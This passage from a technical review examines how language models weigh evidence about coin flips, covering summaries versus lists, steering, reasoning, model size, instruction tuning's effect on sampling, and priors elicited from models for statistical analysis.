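The list affected the next flip more than the statements did, but affected the estimate less. The contrast was sharper in Llama-3.1-8B, whose estimate followed a reported rate with a slope of 0.99 but a list of 64 flips with a slope of only 0.02. Li and colleagues think this partly explains why example flips outweighed stated rates in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, who measured only next-token probabilities.

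A list of flips can shift the model's estimate, and an instruction can shift its next-flip probability, if the model first converts the information into another form. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in the list, its estimate followed the list with a slope of 0.96. After it wrote out sixteen imaginary flips, its next-flip probability followed an instruction with a slope of 0.93.

### Equal estimates that move apart

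A list of 64 flips and a summary of its counts provide the same evidence about a coin. Li and colleagues chose lists and summaries that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen flips to both. Here they asked the model for the probability, as a percentage, that the next flip is heads. The table shows how much higher the estimate was when twelve of the new flips were heads than when four were, along with the weights.

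| Model | Difference after a list | Difference after a summary | Weight of list | Weight of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 0.24 | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.11 | 0.04 | 28 | 107 |
| Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.10 | 64 | 64 |

In four of the six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list, but in Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. So replacing a long record with a summary may change how a model responds to later evidence, even if its current estimate stays the same.

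The distances and the weights can lead to different conclusions. In Llama, the estimate moved further after a summary than after a list, but the two had almost the same weight, because Llama's estimates respond more strongly to both old and new evidence after a summary. The matched estimates show that the predictions will diverge, but the weights are needed to tell whether the model weighs the old evidence differently.

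The number of flips stated in a summary often made little difference. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, Llama treated a summary of 8 flips as if it contained 71 and a summary of 64 as if it contained 52, though both figures are uncertain. People make a similar mistake. Their confidence depends more on the strength of evidence, such as the share of heads, than on its weight, such as the number of flips (Griffin and Tversky, 2012, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*).

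Llama's response to new flips also depends on how they are laid out. When sixteen new flips followed a list of 64 on a separate line, Llama's next-flip probability responded to them with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for a Bayesian. When the same flips continued the original line, the slope was zero. Yet when a hundred flips were listed in a sentence, much as Gupta and colleagues presented them, Llama relied much more on the last fifty than the first. A discount factor fitted to one layout may therefore not apply to another. Samanta and colleagues also found that smaller models could make visibly different predictions when the same flips came in one message instead of one per turn.

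### Reported rates and the wording of the question

Even for a Bayesian, the weight of a reported rate depends on whether the data contradict it. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time and uninformative otherwise reports that a coin lands heads at a rate of 0.25. The Bayesian first predicts heads with probability 0.26. After four heads in sixteen flips, the prediction is 0.25. If there are twelve heads in sixteen flips instead, the probability that the source was right falls to about 1%, and the prediction rises to 0.72.

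Of the six models in the table, only Qwen3-32B handled reports roughly this way. It gave less weight to an unreliable source from the start and abandoned that source's rate more readily after flips that contradicted it, while Llama did neither.

The weight given to a reported rate depended heavily on the question. The expected number of heads in 100 tosses and the percentage chance that the next toss is heads have the same Bayesian answer, but in Qwen3-8B a reported rate was worth 288 flips under the first question and 10 under the second. In Llama, 16 flips did not move the answer at all under the first question, while the reported rate was worth 54 flips under the second.

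The models also held instructed rates less firmly under the other question. When asked for an expected count, none of the six models revised an instructed rate. Under the other question, Llama and Qwen3-8B gave an instruction about as much weight as 50 flips. These figures combine three wordings of the instruction, and only the strongest included a direction to disregard any observations, so some revision under the milder ones may be reasonable.

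### Steering a belief about a coin

To steer a model, Li and colleagues took the average difference in activations between lists with 75% heads and lists with 25% heads. They added this vector once, at the last few positions of a list of sixteen flips. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, this changed the next-flip probability about as much as a real difference between the lists would have.

After sixteen new flips, at most 12% of the effect of steering remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas 42% and 43% of the difference between real lists remained. The effect of steering did not fade when a passage about a town library replaced the new flips, so the new evidence, rather than the extra text, caused the fading.

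Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34% to 61% of the effect, compared with 29% for real lists. This might be because most of its layers carry forward a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. Li and colleagues didn't steer any other model of this kind well enough to compare, so they can't tell whether the design is the cause.

They also left the vector in place at every position, which shifted the log-odds in a way that new flips did not remove. This fits the account of Bigelow and colleagues, who treat steering as a change of prior. The comparison holds for a choice between two hypotheses, where a prior adds a constant to the log-odds. But the influence of a Beta prior shrinks as flips accumulate, so a permanent shift in the log-odds of heads is not equivalent to a different Beta prior.

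### Writing the counts down

When models reasoned before answering, they gave the evidence close to the correct weight. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B on lists and summaries of 64 flips. Without reasoning, the models gave the lists the weight of 17 to 30 flips and the summaries the weight of 16 to 107. With reasoning, they gave both the weight of 58 to 67 flips.

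The models' written reasoning explains this result, because they nearly always wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the totals. For example, they combined 7 heads in 16 flips with 4 in another 16 to get 11 in 32, or 34%.

Their answers followed the written counts even when those were wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a list that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount would change the answer, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer implied by its own count. Counting also made responses longer. With a list of 64 flips, the typical response took between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, more than twice as many as with a summary.

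Reasoning helped less with reported rates, because a rate doesn't include a count of flips to add to the new ones. When given new flips, Qwen3.8-27B ignored the reported rate in 54% of its answers, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. With reasoning, a reported rate had the weight of only 3 to 9 flips on average, but that average combines answers that used quite different methods.

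### Do the models keep a count?

Li and colleagues propose that a model recovers the weight of a belief from the text each time it answers, instead of keeping a count of the evidence. In this account, a steered belief fades quickly because no text supports it, and reasoning helps because it puts the evidence totals into the text.

Li and colleagues tested this in Llama by hiding the first 48 flips of a list of 64 from everything that came after the list. The model had still processed the last 16 flips with access to the first 48, so a running count stored there could have survived. But the weight fell from 14.4 flips to 4.2, and the list's influence on the current prediction fell by about as much. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out a separate store of weight, because it reduced the content and the weight together.

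Attempts to transfer the weight directly also failed. In Qwen3.8-27B, a list of 8 flips had the weight of about 2 new flips, and a list of 64 had the weight of 21. Copying the activations from the end of the long list into the short one left the short list's weight at about 2. Adding the average difference in activations between long and short lists didn't increase it either.

Other evidence makes it harder to accept the strongest form of the claim that there is no count. Chlon and colleagues, for example, used probes to find the counts in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Balcells and colleagues found that predictions decoded from intermediate layers were usually more accurate than the model's own, so activations can contain information that the output doesn't fully use. The models may therefore have the counts in some form but fail to use them properly when they answer. Li and colleagues describe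 their own results as behavioural and leave open how attention recovers the evidence.

The small transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained only on coin flips matched the Bayesian predictor even though they also read the earlier flips, so looking back at the text does not by itself cause the larger models' errors. Those errors more likely come from what the larger models learned to do with ordinary text.

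### Checking a prior set by a prompt

A prior set by a prompt is worth testing with data that contradict it, to see how much of the belief survives. A small version of the test needs four prompts, which combine a stated rate of 25% or 75% heads with sixteen flips containing four or twelve heads. Suppose that, after four and twelve heads respectively, the model predicts 0.25 and 0.45 when the stated rate is 25%, and 0.55 and 0.75 when it is 75%. Raising the stated rate by 0.50 then raises the prediction by 0.30, so a = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Raising the observed share of heads by 0.50 raises the prediction by 0.20, so S = 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. The stated rate is therefore worth 16 × 0.60/0.40 = 24 flips.

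The test should use the same question and layout that will be used in practice. For example, if the goal is a prior with a mean of 0.70 and a strength of 10, reporting a rate of 70% to Qwen3-8B would produce roughly that prior for the percentage question, but one closer to Beta(202, 86) for the expected-count question. Replacing the new flips with unrelated text of the same length shows whether the belief would have faded without them.

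A similar problem arises when people try to change what a model believes about the world. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that simple prompting and direct edits to a model failed to implant facts deeply, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic documents often succeeded. They judged depth partly by whether a new fact carried over to related contexts, which is a harder test than whether the model repeats the fact when asked.

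For a coin, it is probably safer to state the prior as counts, such as 7 heads in 10 earlier flips, and have the model write the running totals before it answers. With reasoning, lists and summaries of 16 flips had the effect of 15 to 16 flips, almost exactly the correct 16.

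## Comparing models by size and by instruction tuning

Larger language models are better at most tasks, but the evidence that they make better predictions about coins is mixed. They often respond more clearly to flips, but they are not reliably closer to the correct Bayesian answer. Instruction tuning has a more consistent effect than size, tending to concentrate a model's answers on one outcome even when the prompt asks for a mixture.

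### What a fair comparison needs

A model's size is its number of weights. To measure the effect of size, a researcher needs models that differ only in size. They should have the same training data, because different texts contain different passages about coins, and the same tokeniser, because some tokenisers split "tails" into several tokens and others don't. They should also have the same instruction tuning, or none. To measure the effect of tuning, the researcher compares a base model with the tuned model made from it, ideally with the same prompt.

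A single error score can hide how models differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the prompt lists many of its flips. A small model gives heads a probability of 0.50 regardless of the flips, while a large model gives 1.00. Both have a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.25 from the correct answer, although one underreacts to the flips and the other overreacts. It is better to report each model's prior mean, the slope of its predictions against the probability of heads stated in a prompt, and their slope against the share of heads in a list of flips.

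### The same training at every size

The best-controlled evidence on size comes from Pythia, a set of base models built for this kind of comparison and all trained on the same text in the same order. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

When the prompt stated a rate of heads, the TVD at each rate hardly changed with model size. The paper concludes that size doesn't substantially change the prior or the use of a stated rate. However, the ranking of the rates by TVD did change with size. A small change in the prior mean is enough to cause this. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 0.58 is closer to a rate of 50% than to 70%, but one that always gives 0.62 is closer to 70%. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of size on the prior mean, but a small effect is possible.

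The log-loss argument predicts a roughly flat prior mean across model sizes, since even a fairly small model can learn how often writers finish such sentences with "heads".

More surprisingly, the larger models benefited no more than the smaller ones from example flips. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, more flips generally brought the predictions closer to the correct rate, but most of the TVDs were higher for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the smaller models. In the caption to their plot, Gupta and colleagues say only that size has no clear effect, which seems the safer conclusion. They also mention a biasing statement there, so the prompts may have stated the 20% rate as well as listing flips, in which case the experiment measured the response to both at once.

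### Larger tuned models overshoot

Samanta and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in BayesBench, but all their models were instruction-tuned. Their 100-flip test used coins of bias 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and covered Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The larger models distinguished the three coins better, with predictions that were further apart. But their predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1, while those of the smaller models tended to stay near 0.50. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 76/102, or about 0.75, and further flips of that coin would not bring the prediction close to 1.

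No single Beta prior can explain overshooting in both directions. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the posterior mean lies between 0.75 and the prior mean, so it can exceed 0.75 only if the prior mean does. But that prior would pull the prediction for the 0.25 coin up towards the middle. Forgetting old flips doesn't explain the overshoot either, because it makes predictions noisier but on average they still match the coin's bias.

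The wording of the question may be responsible for the overshoot. The prompt includes the instruction "Predict the next flip", and the model must choose a letter. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, heads is the best single guess, so a model that picks the best guess will put nearly all its probability on heads. A larger model that detects the bias more reliably would then give more extreme probabilities, even if it could estimate the bias correctly. Samanta and colleagues describe the overshoot as excessive updating. Asking the same models for a percentage would help distinguish the two explanations.

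Li and colleagues saw something similar in two of their larger models. After a list of 64 flips, Qwen3.8-27B's probability of heads on the next flip rose with the share of heads in the list at a slope of 1.38, compared with 0.97 for a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Gemma-3-27B's next-flip predictions were almost deterministic.

### Evidence weight from 8 to 397 billion weights

Li and colleagues measured evidence weight, the number of new flips that would count as much as a model's existing belief, in nine tuned models. A list of 64 flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new flips, rather than 64, and a summary of the counts counted as much as 9 to 151. The table gives the weights for the question about the expected number of heads in 100 tosses.

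| Model | Weights, billions | Used per token, billions | List of 64 | Summary of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 8 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 8 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 12 | 46 | 52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 27 | no reading | no reading |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 27 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 32 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 | 10 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 34 | 100 |
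| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 17 | 20 | 9 |
| Bayesian | | | 64 | 64 |

The three smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen flips whether it described 8 flips or 64. They seem to handle summaries best, largely because 64 happens to be near that range.

The larger models responded more to the stated number of flips, though not always in the right proportion. When the number rose from 8 to 64, the weight should have risen eightfold, but it rose about fivefold in Qwen3-32B and fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B. In Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3-235B, a fourfold increase in the stated number multiplied the weight by 3.2 to 4.8, which is close to correct.

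When asked for the percentage chance of heads on the next toss, the three largest models gave lists and summaries almost the same weight. Lists counted as 23 to 28 flips and summaries as 21 to 32, but both should have counted as 64. Across both questions, the weight given to the evidence was off from 64 by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

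Some of these averages combine very different answers. When Qwen3-235B was given a summary and sixteen new flips, 74% of its expected-count answers repeated the proportion in the summary. The share was 36% for Qwen3.5-122B and 17% for Qwen3.5-397B. Most of Qwen3-235B's answers ignored the new flips and the rest used them, so its weight of 100 doesn't mean that it typically counted the old evidence as 100 flips.

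The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because the models come from three companies and several generations. The three largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-32B uses the most weights per token of the nine.

The fairest comparison in the data is between the three Qwen3 models. With 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, they gave lists the weight of 40, 24 and 34 flips on the expected-count question, and 32, 53 and 28 on the percentage question. Neither series moves steadily towards 64 as the models get larger. The largest model comes from a later release, and the experimenters had to estimate its predictions from sampled answers. The sampling probably matters little, since it gave almost the same weight as token probabilities for Qwen3-32B on the percentage question.

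Findings from small models only partly predicted the behavior of larger ones. Before running the larger local models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The predictions that the wording of the question and the form of the evidence would matter held in five of six cases. More specific predictions, such as how fast a summary's weight would grow with its stated count, held in only three of the eight cases that the researchers could evaluate.

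### How far the results on size conflict

BayesBench shows an effect of model size, while the evidence weights show no steady trend with size. These results are compatible because a model that overreacts equally to old and new flips keeps the same weight. A larger model can therefore be more responsive than a smaller one without being better at balancing old evidence against new.

The estimates that Li and colleagues collected support this. In the three models with 8 to 12 billion weights, the expected number of heads followed the share of heads in a list of 64 flips with slopes of at most 0.32. The slope was 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B. These two larger models followed the proportion more closely, but when asked to count the heads in a list, they gave the right number only 5% and 7% of the time.

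The prior also appeared weaker in the larger Qwen3 model. With no earlier evidence in the prompt, the prior implied by the expected-count estimate was equivalent to about 20 flips in Qwen3-8B and 7.9 in Qwen3-32B. This may be the same effect, since a model that updates slowly on evidence can appear to have a strong prior.

The Pythia result is harder to reconcile with BayesBench. Part of the conflict may come from the measure, since TVD can stay the same while a model goes from underreacting to overreacting. The models and tasks also differ, since the Pythia models continue a sentence about a coin, while the BayesBench models are instruction-tuned and answer a question. Perhaps size helps a tuned model pick the best guess but does little for a base model that is completing a report. Fitting slopes to the Pythia predictions would show whether size had no effect on how the models responded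 to flips.

### Three proprietary models

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, whose sizes are not public. They could see only these models' replies, so they asked each for a single whole number. The table compares the weights with those of two open models tested in the same way.

| Model | List, expected count | Summary, expected count | List, percentage | Summary, percentage |
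|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 57 | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 103 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Bayesian | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The proprietary models came much closer to 64. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly correct for both lists and summaries. GPT-6 Sol gave about the right weight to lists but too little to summaries, so it would revise its estimate too quickly after reading a summary.

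Reasoning probably accounts for Claude's result. It can't be switched off, and even at the lowest setting Claude reasoned before 98% of its answers, typically for 156 tokens. Open models also gave evidence nearly the right weight when they reasoned. The other two models had reasoning switched off, although Gemini still reasoned on 5% of prompts. Their results suggest that a model can balance old and new flips without writing out the counts, but we can't tell from the replies what computation preceded them.

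The three models gave a reported rate a weight of 0.7 to 2.1 flips. That is about right for this test, since the same calculation gives a weight of roughly one flip for a Bayesian who takes the source's accuracy into account. The prompts said that the source was accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, and sixteen flips can quickly discredit a wrong report. The two open models gave reported rates a weight of about 7 to 27 flips.

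These are the best results in the comparison, but they can't be credited to size. The companies don't publish the models' designs or training methods, and any of these could be responsible.

### What tuning does to sampling

The comparison is easier to control for instruction tuning, because researchers can test a base model and the tuned model made from it. Jang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model a target distribution, asked for one answer at a time and collected 200 answers per target. With tuning, the average TVD from the targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen.

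The base models' lower scores don't show that they used the stated rates. The table adds two simple predictors to the results for Llama and Mistral. One ignores the target and gives every option the same probability, and the other always gives a single most likely answer.

| Target | Even spread | Llama base | Llama tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Most likely only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
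| Five equal options | 0 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Five options, two peaks | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Five options, one peak | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

A model that ignored every target and spread its answers evenly would score 0.18, slightly better than any of the three base models. The tuned Qwen model's scores are identical to those in the last column for all five targets. So the gap between base and tuned models partly measures how concentrated their answers are, and is less informative about how well they follow the target. The tuned Llama model came much closer to the 70/30 target than its base version did, with a TVD of 0.02 instead of 0.15.

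The Llama base model could use the targets when Jang and colleagues asked it instead for a list of 20 samples. Its average TVD fell to about 0.08, lower than an even spread could achieve. The tuned model scored about 0.06 in the same test.

The prompts differed between the two kinds of model. The base models saw three example questions with answers, because they don't follow bare instructions reliably, and the tuned models saw only the request. To remove this difference, the experimenters used the same three-example prompt for every version and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor, and added it back to the base model:

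new weights = base weights + factor × (tuned weights − base weights)

A factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. The experimenters tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and on OLMo-2-7B after its first stage of tuning.

| Factor | TVD, OLMo-2 | TVD, Qwen2.5 | Probability of Qwen2.5's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
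| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The TVD rose with the factor, apart from a tiny dip at 0.25 for OLMo-2, so the change in weights is enough to concentrate the answers. The tuned Qwen model had a TVD of 0.46 under the shared prompt and 0.54 in its usual chat format, so the weights account for roughly three-quarters of the difference between its base and tuned versions, and the prompt format accounts for the rest.

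OLMo-2's developers released a version from each stage of tuning. The average TVD was 0.24 for the base model and 0.32 after training on example responses. It rose to 0.41 after training on people's preferences between responses, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so these figures don't show what any stage would do alone.

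More training isn't enough to cause the effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model pretrained on trillions more tokens without instructions. Its TVD was 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20. This supports the view that the concentration comes from training a model to give good responses, where repeating one good answer is usually safe.

The same tests on newer and larger tuned models, using the same five targets, suggest that neither size nor a later release removes the problem. Llama-3.3-70B had an average TVD of about 0.47, worse than the 0.34 of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4 did better than most, at about 0.29. These models differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison shows only that a larger model can be more concentrated than a smaller one.

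### Choosing a number

Asking a model for a random number is like asking it for the first coin flip, but with more possible outcomes. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 open models for a random integer from 1 to N, for five values of N up to 100. He calculated the probability of each number from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers.

In a model that reads numbers one digit at a time, the probability of the token "1" covers every answer that starts with 1. To get the probability of a particular number, we also have to multiply by the probabilities of what follows, a step that "heads" and "tails" don't usually need. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.50, and after that digit it stops with probability 0.10 and writes "7" with probability 0.60. The probability of answering 1 is 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. The probability of answering 17 is 0.30 (0.50 × 0.60)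 times the probability of stopping after the "7". Ansari added the probabilities of two spellings of each number, with and without a leading space, and renormalised over the valid answers.

In all fifteen models whose base and tuned versions both gave usable answers, the tuned version was further from uniform. When Gemma-3-4B chose numbers from 1 to 30, its TVD from uniform was 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after, close to the maximum of 0.967. The tuned version gave 17 a probability of essentially 1. The base version of OLMo-2-7B had a TVD of only 0.063.

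As in the experiments on stated targets, the base models saw examples and the tuned models didn't. But Ansari began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: ", so the next token should be a number in both cases. This rules out that the tuned models only seemed concentrated because they opened with a phrase such as "Sure". A common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens raised the TVD by a median of only 0.035, so the concentration was already in the models' probabilities.

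The tuned models shared some habits:

- They almost never chose the first or last number in the range. Base models chose these 30% to 60% as often as a typical number in between.
- They avoided round numbers. Leaving out the ends of the range, multiples of 10 had at most 12% of the probability that a uniform choice would give them, compared with 92% to 112% in base models.
- For numbers from 1 to 100, most of them favoured odd numbers. Base models had a weaker preference of the same kind.

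People have similar habits. Across four studies, 28% of 1,770 people asked to choose a number from 0 to 9 picked 7. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous and rule out the ends of the range as too obvious. Their account doesn't include avoiding round numbers, a habit the models showed only after tuning.

After tuning, the most likely number from 1 to 10 was usually 7, but over wider ranges it varied by model. The probability of 17 rose with tuning in ten of the fifteen pairs and fell in five. Models also differ in how concentrated their answers are. When Jang and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time and produced 59 different numbers.

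These habits can't explain why models favour heads, since a coin has no round numbers and no middle of the range. But they affect how to interpret a tuned model's first flip. Suppose tuning multiplies the log-odds of heads by four. A base probability of 0.60 becomes 0.84, and 0.70 becomes 0.97. The higher figures are still the tuned model's prior mean in the formal sense, but they are weak evidence of the rate of heads the model would give if asked for an estimate.

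### Better use of a stated rate, worse sampling

Gupta and colleagues found that tuned models did somewhat better than base models when the prompt stated a coin's rate of heads, while Jang and colleagues found that tuned models were further from the stated distributions. Differences in the rates they tested may explain much of this disagreement.

The choice of stated rates can change which model has the lower average TVD. For example, one model might ignore the rate and always give heads a probability of 0.70, while another uses the rate only to identify the likelier outcome and always gives that outcome. Over rates from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, their average TVDs are 0.31 and 0.23, so the second model looks better. Over only the two coin-like targets that Jang and colleagues used, 50% and 70%, the averages are 0.10 and 0.40, so the first looks much better.

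The tuned models' results fit the second pattern fairly well, since their advantage in the coin experiment was greatest at 0% and 100%. So tuning may help a model act on a stated rate but make it worse at producing that rate. The dice results are consistent with this, since base models generally did better on dice, where several outcomes should usually keep some probability.

The evidence on how instruction tuning changes the response to flips is less consistent. The fitted discount factors fell with tuning in two models and rose in a third.

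### Training that restores flexibility

If instruction tuning concentrates a model's answers because it rewards one good response, training on varied responses should reduce that concentration. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) follows this idea by training on more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including people's differing preferences and draws from numerical distributions. Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so the model lowers its loss by matching the spread of answers in the data.

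The paper distinguishes between examples that remind a model of a skill it already has and examples that describe a new distribution the model must follow against its own prior. Standard tuning helped with the first use but hurt the second. On datasets kept out of training, models trained with *Spectrum Tuning* often covered more of the valid options and matched the target distributions more closely than both the base models and their usual tuned versions. A list of flips from an unusual coin is a simple example of the second use, so this kind of training may improve a tuned model's predictions about coins.

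Another approach is to train a model to imitate a Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues had trained this way to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user wanted. From these choices, the model has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

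The experiment compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B. One learned from the flights the user wanted, and the other from the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which kept a probability distribution over the user's possible preferences and updated it after each choice. The first model agreed with the Bayesian program 69% of the time and the second 84%. The original model's rate was close to the 33% expected by chance.

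Part of that advantage is built into the test, which scores agreement with the program that the second model imitated. But other results suggest that this model learned more than a list of recommendations. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on true choices. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly when Tsvilodub and colleagues reordered the earlier rounds, as exchangeability requires.

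Linear probes recovered the program's beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian recommendations. Moving those beliefs into the other model made it agree with the program more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained model did. Training on Bayesian recommendations therefore seems to have improved both the beliefs and how the model used them.

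The choice of training answers also affects the probabilities a model learns for coins. Suppose coins have uniformly distributed biases and a prompt shows 7 heads in 10 flips. A Bayesian asked for a single prediction would always say heads. A model trained on such predictions would therefore learn to give heads a probability of 1, while a model trained on actual next flips would learn the correct probability, 0.67. The flight models similarly put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did.

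Actual outcomes are noisier, however, so a model may need many of them to learn the right probabilities. This could be why the flight model learned less from the true choices. For coins, a researcher could avoid the noise by training on the Bayesian's probabilities, 0.67 for heads and 0.33 for tails, instead of its best guess.

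## Using an elicited prior in a statistical analysis

A language model's prior is useful in statistics if it makes estimates from little data more accurate. A researcher can put the data in the prompt and let the model predict in context, which leaves the prior implicit. The researcher can instead elicit the prior, as statisticians have long done with human experts. This means asking the model to state a prior, such as the α and β of a Beta distribution, and then updating it in ordinary statistical software. Iterated learning, which Zhu and Griffiths used, could also supply the prior, but most applied studies ask the model for one directly.

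Statistical software gives a stated prior exactly the weight its strength implies, whereas language models that update in context often give old evidence too much or too little weight. But the software can't correct a prior that is wrong.

### Three priors and ten flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time and a researcher has only ten flips. With a Beta prior of mean m and strength s, the estimate after n flips has a mean squared error of

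[s²(m − θ)² + nθ(1 − θ)] / (s + n)²

The first term comes from the error in the prior mean and the second from chance in the flips. The table gives the square root, which is the typical size of the error.

| Prior | Estimate after 3 heads in 10 | Typical error, 10 flips | Typical error, 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed frequency) | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
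| Good, Beta(4, 6) | 0.35 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| Biased, Beta(7, 3) | 0.50 | 0.213 | 0.055 |
| Overconfident, Beta(50, 50) | 0.48 | 0.182 | 0.103 |

The good prior helps substantially, since a researcher with a uniform prior would need about 24 flips to do as well, but it makes little difference by 100 flips. The biased prior adds the most error at first, but most of that extra error is gone after 100 flips. The overconfident prior has the same mean as the uniform prior, so all of its extra error comes from its strength, and after 100 flips its error is still more than twice that of the uniform prior. It also understates the uncertainty. After three heads in ten flips, its 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.57 and excludes the true value.

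*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives a rule for when a normal prior beats a flat one. Let δ be the distance from the prior mean to the truth, τ the prior's standard deviation, and σ² the variance of a single observation. The prior helps at every sample size when δ is at most about 1.4τ, so a prior centred some way from the truth can still help if it is wide enough. When δ is larger, the prior helps only while n is below σ²/(δ² − 2τ²). The rule assumes normal data and uncorrelated features, but it sorts the coin priors correctly. The mean of Beta(4, 6) is 0.7 standard deviations from the truth, that of Beta(7, 3) is 2.9 and that of Beta(50, 50) is 4.0.

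### Priors for predictive models

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi applied elicitation to linear predictive models in *AutoElicit*. These models multiply each feature of a case, such as a patient's age, by a coefficient and add up the results. Each coefficient is unknown, like a coin's bias, and needs a prior.

A language model, in the role of an expert, gave its best guess of each coefficient and a standard deviation. These two numbers define a normal distribution. To reduce the influence of wording, each half of the prompt was rephrased ten times by a model, which gave 100 combinations. The final prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting distributions, so it gets wider when different phrasings produce different answers.

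The experiments used priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on six datasets. One was synthetic, with the equation y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ stated in the prompt. Four were public medical datasets on heart disease, diabetes, thyroid disease and breast cancer. The last was a private dataset on urinary tract infections in people with dementia. It had 371 labelled days from 78 people and ten features from sensors in their homes.

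The baseline was a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on every coefficient. At every training size on every dataset, at least one of the three language models gave a better prior. On the synthetic task, mean squared error after five examples was about ten times lower with elicited priors, but the advantage had disappeared by 20 examples. On the heart disease data, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned standard normal priors, so using it made no difference. On the infection data, all three elicited priors improved accuracy at every training size. With an elicited prior and about 15 labels, the predictive model reached the accuracy that it reached 220 days later in the study with the standard normal prior.

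The infection result is the most persuasive because the data were private and every model helped. The claim about "at least one" model is weaker because a researcher has to pick a model before knowing which will do best. Capstick and colleagues suggest choosing with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two priors assign to the observed data.

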